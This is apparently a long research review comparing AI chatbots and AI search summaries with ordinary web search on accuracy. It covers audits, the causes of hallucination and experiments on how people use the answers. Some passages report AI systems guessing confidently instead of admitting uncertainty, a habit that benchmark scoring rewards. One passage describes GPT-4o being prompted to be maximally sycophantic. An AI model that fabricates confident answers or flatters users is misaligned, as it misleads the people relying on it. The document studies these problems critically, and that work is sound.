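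Forum AI's comparison of chatbots is also uncertain. Across all topics, it found factual errors in about 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. AI judges graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The judges therefore still disagreed with the experts on 14% of grades, which is higher than the error rate they found for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to see the underlying data. Claude had done better than ChatGPT in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, repeating false claims in 10% of its answers compared with ChatGPT's 40%, according to TechBriefly (2025). Each chatbot had answered only 30 prompts, so these percentages correspond to three answers and twelve. A user deciding between Claude and ChatGPT could choose either one, depending on which comparison they read.

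Chatbots do much better on straightforward questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, three others scored above 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85.0%. In a later check without answer options, accuracy was 16–17% lower on average. It dropped much further when the researchers added a subtle falsehood to the question, as a user who misremembers the story might. Chatbots that had answered 88–96% of the well-formed questions correctly got between 19% and 70% of these right. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but the results from NPR suggest that false premises still lead to errors.

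### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

All these tests concern the news, and most use questions designed to be difficult. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis instead ran 55,393 trending Google searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They had a language model split each overview into single factual claims, about 13 on average, and compare every claim with the text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

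Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another.

An unsupported claim can still be true. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so the claim counted as unsupported whether or not AXS was selling tickets. The method also creates some apparent errors. Xu and colleagues did not read cited posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms. If those posts supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page, so a temperature that was accurate when Google displayed it looked invented.

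A claim in an AI Overview can be supported by its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. An overview can also mislead by leaving out important information, such as a warning, and checking each claim it makes won't reveal the omission. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, cites an earlier study of questions about baby care and pregnancy in which the vast majority of overviews omitted basic medical safeguards.

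The contradicted claims are the most worrying because the evidence against them is in a linked source, but nothing in the overview reveals it. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

About 42% of the overviews had support for every claim, while fewer than 3% lacked it for more than half of their claims. Overviews about health had the highest share of supported claims, at 95%, but there were only 74 of them. Half of the searches were about sport, so the overall rate may not apply to the questions people ask on an ordinary day.

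A page of links makes no claims of its own, so researchers can't give it the same kind of error rate, but they can rate the sites it links to. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. Social media and other user-generated content made up 14% of the citations and 50% of the first-page links. But people rarely open links at random, and the first link alone averaged 0.78, slightly above the 0.74 for the overviews' sources on the same searches. Someone who opens the top result therefore gets, on average, a source at least as credible as those the overview cites. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the overviews' claims matched them, so citing better pages would not by itself make the overviews more faithful to their sources.

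### Why models guess

Errors would do less harm if chatbots reliably said "I don't know" when they lacked an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such errors to two stages of training.

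In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model processes a huge amount of text and learns to produce text like it. Models hardly ever misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. From many sentences about when people were born, a model also learns where a date belongs, but because birthdays follow no pattern, it can't work out the date for someone who wasn't in the text. Any date it produces would look plausible, even though 364 of the 365 possible dates would be wrong.

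Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are valid and half are random errors. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that almost never wrote errors would have to give them very low probabilities, and would then also be good at sorting. So a model that sorts badly must write errors. The researchers prove that

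share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (share of statements it sorts wrongly) − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid responses to a question and *E* the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is 2/364, or about 0.005. The last term, *δ*, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and *δ* is negligible, at least 19% of its birthday answers will be wrong.

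"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a rule of thumb for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how many remain unseen. This is why a model gets Einstein's birthday right but may invent one for somebody whose date of birth appeared in a single obituary.

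These results describe a model fresh from pretraining. In the second stage, when developers train the model to be a useful assistant, they could teach it to avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model reliably answers 70 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right.

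| | Guesses on the other 30 | Says "I don't know" to the other 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (the usual score) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 0 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 1 point | 52 | 70 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points | 4 | 70 |

Under the usual scoring, guessing earns six more points but produces 24 false answers. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

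This explains why guessing is rewarded, but not how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from test scores. Chatbots with web search can also look up what they never learned. When Suzgun and colleagues turned search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. But a chatbot that searches can miss the right page or rely on the wrong one, and these failures caused over 70% of the errors in their main test. Once a chatbot had found a correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer.

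### What a "hallucination rate" measures

Some tests now penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's best model had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

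These percentages cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They measure how often it gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of saying that it didn't know. In the invented example, the model that guesses gets 76 of the 100 questions right but has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all 24 of its failures are wrong answers. The model that says "I don't know" has a rate of zero, as would a model that refused every question.

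The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends on both this rate and the model's accuracy. If a model with a hallucination rate of 59% gets 60% of the questions right, it answers 59% of the remaining 40% wrongly, or about 24% of all questions. If it gets 90% right, it answers about 6% wrongly.

Companies add to the confusion by also calling results from other tests "hallucination rates." OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% (Fortune, 2026), which the company later changed. That figure and the 51% rate published elsewhere come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't mean either is false, and readers can't compare them without knowing what each test counts.

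The gap between 59% and 4% still matters to a lay user. When Gemini 4 Argon can't answer such a question correctly, it will nearly always decline. GPT-6.2 Astra will more often answer anyway, leaving the user to notice the error.

### Why the errors are hard to see

A poor web page often has visible flaws, such as spelling mistakes, no named author, or a shop selling the product that the article recommends. These flaws don't prove that the facts are wrong, but a publisher who doesn't pay for editing probably doesn't pay for fact-checking either, so the look of a page is some evidence of its accuracy.

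Fluent, detailed writing is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot's answer than in a person's. A model learns to write well from patterns that appear throughout its training text, but a particular fact may appear there once or not at all. Its grammar is therefore just as good when it gives a birthday it has never encountered as when it gives Einstein's. Tests that reward guessing also favour precise answers, because "30 September" can earn a point while "sometime in autumn" earns none. As a result, a wrong answer may include the kind of detail that people associate with knowledge.

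Errors in chatbot answers can be hard to notice. In one case that Forum AI found, Claude attributed two quotations about the Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when they came from Adelita Grijalva. Because the surname and party were right, a reader who didn't follow Arizona politics would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Claude had the best sources of the four chatbots but still made a factual error in 41% of its answers. Forum AI told reporters that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. Length may be part of the reason, since a thorough answer makes more claims that could be wrong.

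The difference between web pages and chatbots is one of degree. Some false pages look respectable. Blachez describes EUInfo.net, a site made to look like a European news outlet, whose owners registered it one day before it published a false story about Germany's chancellor. Le Chat cited the site as a source. Chatbots sometimes express doubt, as ChatGPT did about the Taiwanese petition, but a reader can't rely on getting such a warning, or on finding it before the sixth paragraph. A chatbot that wrongly claimed cooked rice keeps for ten days could use the same even tone as if it had said four, and add the same good advice about cooling the rice quickly.

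## Do people reach better answers with a chatbot or with a search engine?

NPR's test covered what the tools displayed, but not what readers concluded from it. To measure that, researchers randomly assign people to answer a question with either a chatbot or a search engine, then grade their answers.

The results are mixed. On political questions, chatbot users were about as well informed as search users. In a shopping experiment, chatbot users were as accurate as search users and twice as fast when the model made no mistake, but about half of them chose wrongly when it did. In a large medical experiment, chatbot users were worse at naming what might be wrong than people who mostly used search engines and health websites, even though the models could nearly always name it on their own.

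### A car the model got wrong

Spatharioti and colleagues posted one of the earliest such experiments in 2023. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service in a city and to choose between two SUVs, five times. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, counting all the space behind the driver's seat with the other seats folded down. Some participants looked up the measurements with a search engine that drew on Bing. The others used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered in prose, but it couldn't refer back to earlier questions, as chatbots usually can.

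The AI group took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for the search group. People in the AI group typed fewer queries but asked for more in each one. Some asked for the ratio of cargo space to length for both cars at once, so the model had to supply four measurements and do the division. Search queries were simpler, and many named only a single car. On the first four tasks, the AI group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

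The researchers picked the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. For one of the cars, a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the car with the most space appear to have the least. Accuracy was 47% in the AI group and 93% in the search group. Yet the two groups gave their results similarly high ratings for reliability, and the AI group was much happier with the experience (4.41 out of 5, against 3.10).

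The researchers reviewed the queries and found that 27 of the 51 people in the AI group had received a wrong answer, and all 27 had followed it. The other 24 had received correct answers and chosen correctly. Nobody who saw a wrong measurement asked about it again. In the earlier formula, *a* and *b* were both 1, so the group's accuracy equaled the accuracy of the answers it received.

The error was easy to miss for several reasons. The figure was a real measurement of the right car, but not the one the task called for. Only someone who knows roughly how much an SUV holds would see that it was abnormally small. A specifications page usually lists both measurements with labels, so readers can see that there are two, but someone who had asked the model a single question had one number and nothing to compare it with. The tool had also done well on four similar tasks, and participants earned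 the same $4 whichever car they chose.

People who asked for less at a time did better. All 11 who sent four or more queries got correct figures, while most of the 23 who sent one query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the task's instructions. Participants chose how to ask, so this doesn't prove that splitting up a question prevents errors. But the model seems to have given wrong answers most often when people asked a single complex question, the approach that saves the most effort.

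How much this matters depends on how common such questions are. Taken at face value, the AI group was 3 percentage points more accurate than the search group on routine tasks and 46 points less accurate on the hard one, so the two tools would be equally accurate overall if about 6% of questions were like the one about the 4Runner. But the 3-point lead may not be real, and without it even a few such questions would make search more accurate. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current chatbot can look up the measurements online, so the 47% figure is a poor guide to how often people go wrong today. The way people treated the wrong answers has probably dated less, although a second experiment by the same team found that coloured warnings on doubtful figures led more people to double-check.

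*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among 80 crowdworkers judging whether claims were true. People who read a model's explanation worked faster than people who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing people both the explanation and the search results did not improve on search results alone. AI summaries also appear alongside sources, so if this result carries over, having the sources on the same screen is not enough to protect readers from a mistaken summary.

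### Learning about politics

Wrong answers about politics could mislead many voters at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated this risk around the British general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters and experiments with 2,858 other people.

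In the survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or political issues in the previous four weeks. The question covered current affairs in general, so the share who used a chatbot to decide how to vote was probably smaller. Only 9% of respondents said they had found out about political issues from chatbots, compared with 29% from internet search and 54% from television. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 89% found the replies useful and 87% thought they seemed accurate.

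To test whether this confidence in chatbots was justified, the researchers had 1,147 people each research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and the rest used internet search. Before and after their research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. The two topics they hadn't researched served as a baseline, because any change in those ratings could not have come from the research.

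After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it slightly more and false ones slightly less, by at most about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The change was nearly the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

The study's title claims equal effectiveness, which is a stronger claim than finding no difference. An experiment can fail to find a difference because none exists or because it isn't precise enough to detect one. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05, on the scale of their statistical model, as negligible. Their best estimate of the difference between the tools was 0.02, which is within that limit, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. To establish that the tools were equivalent, the whole interval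 would have to fit between −0.05 and 0.05, a range less than half as wide.

Researching a topic at all had an effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so the gap between the tools could be as large as a third of that effect in favour of search, or half of it in favour of chatbots. The evidence that people became better informed by using chatbots is firmer, because the effect of research is clearly above zero and the results looked similar for all three models.

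The answer key also had flaws. For example, it counted as false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some have claimed that. A participant who learned this would have lost marks, so the more statements like this there are, the more the scores would tend to hide a difference between the tools.

A further 1,711 people took part in experiments on prompting. Some used GPT-4o with hidden instructions that listed their existing beliefs and told the model to be "as sycophantic as possible", meaning that it should tell them what they wanted to hear. For others, the model was told to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither set of instructions made a detectable difference to what people believed.

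This offers only limited reassurance. The instructions to persuade allowed only accurate information and logical arguments, so the experiment didn't test a chatbot that lies. A chatbot that flatters people mostly leaves their views unchanged, and a single session gave that effect little time to accumulate. The researchers also compared these versions with ordinary GPT-4o, not with search.

Two American experiments also found little difference between the tools. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey gave nationally representative samples ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. In most respects their results did not differ substantively from those of Google users, but they understood the material they had researched better.

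However, averages can hide differences between groups. The title of *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* summarizes the findings of an audit of news retrieved by a GPT-4o chatbot and a 922-person experiment on political knowledge.

In the most recent comparison, *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people used either GPT-5-mini or a search engine to research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water or make students wear uniforms. They listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users came up with an average of 2.77 new arguments and search users with 2.58, and the two groups justified their own opinions about equally well. Neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbot group took about eight minutes and the search group about five and a half, perhaps because the chatbot's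 replies were long.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen counted arguments without checking whether they were true, so their experiment measured how much people picked up but not how often they were misled. With 194 people, it could easily have missed a small difference. The debates were also old, so participants may already have known most of the arguments.

In one experiment, people answered in-depth questions better with a chatbot that had a reliable source to work from. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either the ordinary digital guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot with access to the official guide. Since the information came from the voter guide in both cases, the chatbot probably helped because voters could ask for the relevant part instead of looking for it.

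### Where the diagnosis got lost

People in the political experiments only had to type in the topic, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness has to describe it first. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in a study of 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that might arise at home. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants imagined that they were the patient and had to choose between five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name any medical conditions that had influenced the choice. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of them. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command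 R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions. They checked how often each model had mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant. Together, these measures help show at which step the correct answer was lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
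|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second has a lot to do with what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never supplied the rest. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Participants left out these details even though they had the whole description in front of them. Someone who is actually ill has no written description and has to work out which sensations are worth mentioning.

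One missing detail can change a chatbot's advice. Two people described the student's headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency in the model, but the model also should have asked how quickly the headache started, as a doctor would after hearing about a terrible headache and a stiff neck.

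The models also caused some of the failures in the conversations. In two cases, the model focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Sometimes a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user provided more detail.

The drop from the second row to the third happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models did this in about 69% of conversations on average, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers were correct, so at least half of those conversations still ended in a wrong answer. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. They were therefore only slightly better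 at picking out the relevant conditions than someone choosing from the models' suggestions at random.

The gap between the models and their users may be somewhat smaller than it looks. An answer was correct if it included one relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and the models probably listed more conditions than the participants, whose lists were short. But this can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because both groups answered the same question under the same rules. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the control group, although fewer than half of that group's answers included one.

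Chatbot users and the control group did not differ significantly in deciding what to do. Across all groups, about 43% of choices matched the doctors'. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, so the gap between the models and their users was smaller here. Deciding what to do is the more important of the two questions for a real patient, since someone who goes to hospital for the wrong reason will still see a doctor.

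Participants were paid £2.25 to play a role, and nobody's health was at stake. People in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or they might panic and describe them less well. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 13,917 Fitbit users who discussed their own symptoms with an experimental Google system. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user about the symptoms before listing possible diagnoses.

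When a health professional had diagnosed a participant, the researchers could compare that diagnosis with the system's list of five possible ones. The versions that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that left users to decide what to mention. So people with real symptoms also tend to leave out things that matter, and a model can get many of them by asking. But Breda and colleagues didn't compare the system with a search engine, and they measured whether its list contained the diagnosis, not whether the user believed it. An interview can prevent the first loss in the table, but the second could remain.

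### Finding a service or a phone number

*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, 2025) reports a study in which 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, used Microsoft Copilot or Google to find information about using the health system. Their eight tasks included finding a mental health centre near a patient in a rural area and listing the conditions for a travel allowance. People in the Google group were told to search in a private browser window to keep AI summaries out of the comparison. The study ran from November 2024 to January 2025.

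Overall accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks. Among participants asked to name the government service that handles aged care applications, 84% of Copilot users got it right, compared with 58% of Google users. Copilot users also listed more of the conditions for the allowance (4.67 out of 6, compared with 3.43). Google users did better at finding the mental health centre and on both tasks that asked for contact details, though none of these three differences is statistically clear. The pattern makes sense, because a tool that collects and summarises information is useful for listing conditions, but a clinic's address is easy to get from its own page.

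Simmich points out that the scoring gave credit for correct information but didn't deduct points for wrong information. The typical Copilot answer was more than twice as long as the typical Google one, possibly because people copied from Copilot. Longer answers have more chances to include something correct, so Copilot's small overall lead could come from the scoring.

Copilot users also did better than Copilot alone. When the researchers pasted the scenarios into it before the study, it scored 58.2%, ten points below what its users later scored. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the users did far worse than the models. The users in Queensland may have opened the sources, asked follow-up questions or tried again when an answer was obviously wrong. Copilot may also have improved in the meantime, and the earlier score came from only three attempts per scenario, so the ten-point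 gap is rough. Still, a lay user can confirm a phone number or the name of a clinic by opening a single page, but needs much more knowledge to tell which of two suggested illnesses fits a set of symptoms.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in how often the tool was right, how much the user had to tell it, and what the comparison group was allowed to use.

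| Experiment | Was the AI tool right? | Facts the user had to supply | Sources open to the comparison group | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, routine tasks | Nearly always | The two cars and the measure | Bing results and the pages behind them | About equal |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, the 4Runner | About half the time | The same | The same | Search |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Not measured | A topic | Internet search | No difference found |
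| Ash and colleagues | Not known, but it had the official guide | A ballot measure | A digital voter guide | Chatbot, on in-depth questions |
| Bean and colleagues, naming conditions | Nearly always, with all the facts | Symptoms and medical history | Anything they would use at home | Comparison group |
| Simmich | Somewhat over half the time | The patient's place and needs | Google without AI summaries | About equal |

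The car experiment is the best evidence on how the tool's accuracy affects people's answers, because the same people used the same tool on questions it could and couldn't answer. Search users got about 92% right on both kinds of question, while the AI group dropped from 95% to 47%. When a question contains everything the model needs and people follow its answer, they do as well as the model. An experimenter can therefore make either tool look better by choosing the questions, which is one reason to be careful with headlines claiming that one beats the other.

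Bean and colleagues' result shows that a model's accuracy on complete questions isn't enough if users ask incomplete ones. Someone with leftover rice may ask how long it keeps in the fridge and not think to mention that it sat on the counter all afternoon. A chatbot can answer that question correctly and still leave the person with bad advice. A web page is written for all readers, so it has to list what matters for everyone, including how quickly to cool the rice. Readers can then recognise their own situation in the text, which is easier than knowing in advance which details to mention.

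This may be partly why Bean and colleagues' control group did comparatively well. A page about headaches can list the warning signs, and a person who has just read that the pain "came on suddenly" may spot the match. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the details missing from the conversations and the improvement Breda and colleagues got by having the model ask questions.

The effect of letting the comparison group choose its own sources is harder to assess, because no experiment varied only that. Most of Bean and colleagues' control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Some also relied on what they already knew. The NHS site probably suited the task unusually well, because the researchers had based the scenarios on British clinical guidelines and the possible answers on the services the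 NHS offers. People in a country without such a site might have got much less out of searching.

Ash and colleagues' comparison group had the opposite problem, because its members had only one long document to look through. They might have done better or worse if they could also have used news reports and campaign websites. Restricting people's sources shows the difference between two tools more clearly, but letting them search freely is closer to the choice they actually face. Neither kind of comparison covers the very common cases where people ask a chatbot and then look something up, or search and get an AI summary first.

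The studies also measured success differently. Bean and colleagues scored people on naming medical conditions, Luettgau and colleagues measured shifts in belief, and Yu and Karatoprak Ersen counted new arguments. A chatbot that fails to get a diagnosis across to people might still teach them a good deal about immigration. The three differences in the table fit the results, but the experiments are too few and vary in too many other ways to show how much each difference contributes.

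### What newer models could change

Apart from Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's, all of these head-to-head experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have more knowledge and can usually search the web, which should help with questions like the one about the 4Runner. It would have helped less in the medical experiment, where the models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given all the facts. Even a perfect model could have added only about five percentage points at that stage. To close the rest of the gap, a chatbot would have to elicit the facts from its users and make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

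Newer chatbots may well be better at this too, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, improved a great deal just from being instructed to conduct an interview. But Bean and colleagues found that the usual tests would not show whether a model had improved. Scores on medical exam questions hardly predicted how well people did with a model. When the researchers had a language model play the patient instead of the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who tests only with simulated patients could easily conclude that a chatbot is ready when it is not.

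A much larger trial has finished, but its results are not yet on the public register. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, had 6,360 people assess short medical scenarios between April and July 2025 using either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. They first answered without help and could revise their answer after using the tool. Comparing the two answers will make it possible to count how many people the chatbot led from a wrong answer to a right one, and how many from a right answer to a wrong one.

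Two smaller trials aim to address the problems that Bean and colleagues described. Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting participants for *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which will compare a structured chatbot with a standard one. The researchers hope the structured chatbot will help people share their symptoms more fully and interpret the advice better. Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* will give some participants a three-minute lesson before they use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI, and will test whether the lesson helps them recognise more of the relevant conditions and warning signs.

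## What do people go by when they decide whether to believe an answer?

In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, the models usually mentioned a relevant condition, but participants were barely better than chance at picking it out from the other suggestions. Like most chatbot users, they had little besides the text to judge by. Such people look for cues, which are features that seem to show whether an answer is right, such as a confident tone or a link to a source.

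A cue is useful only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. If a chatbot uses the same confident tone in every answer, someone who goes by tone will believe the wrong answers as readily as the right ones. Researchers therefore need to know whether people who follow a cue become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether the cue makes them believe answers more.

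### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Users don't usually see these probabilities, although they are a fair guide to whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information people get from the text of the answer.

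In their first set of experiments, 122 Americans judged answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam-style multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. To measure its confidence, the researchers then asked it whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers told participants with trivia questions not to look anything up.

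The researchers compared the two kinds of confidence on calibration error and discrimination. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and averaged the gaps. To measure discrimination, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

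An invented example shows how the two measures work. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its confidence is 80% for five answers, four of which are right, and 40% for the other five, two of which are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its calibration error is zero. A reader who goes by length is 90% sure of the five longest answers and 80% sure of the rest, but only three of the five answers in each group are right. She is overconfident by 30 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second, an average of 25.

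Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. Counting ties as half, the model is more confident in the right answer in 17 pairs, or 71%. The reader is more confident in the right answer in 12, or 50%, which is no better than guessing. The model's confidence could help her decide which answers to doubt, but none of that information has reached her.

The real gaps were similar in kind:

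| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model (percentage points) | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Calibration error of its readers (percentage points) | 26 | 29 | 17 |
| Discrimination of the model | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination of its readers | 59% | 60% | 59% |

Readers were slightly better than guessing at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but much worse than the models. With GPT-3.5, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic scored 60% on this task and the others scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance.

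Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted questions at every level of model confidence, so they included many more hard ones than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. A reader who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have been close for the full set but counted as overconfident in the experiment. This matters less for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time in both the full set and the sample. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

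Showing people the model's confidence would help, but only up to a point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews a range of models and methods and puts their discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, at about 70–85% on realistic factual questions. At that level, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to get its error rate down to 5%.

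### Length and fluency

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The 179 participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the longer explanations didn't help them spot errors, as their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

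On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge, so even participants who were right to doubt the model often chose another wrong answer.

People also favour long answers when they ask their own questions. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from users who compared two anonymous chatbots that could search the web. Longer answers tended to win, though this preference was about half as strong when people wanted a simple fact. People don't necessarily believe the answer they prefer, and a longer answer to a complicated question may well be more useful. But length can also make errors harder to catch. In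 *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI-generated answers with the help of a model's explanations worked quickly but relied on the explanations too much, and some evidence suggested that long answers made this worse.

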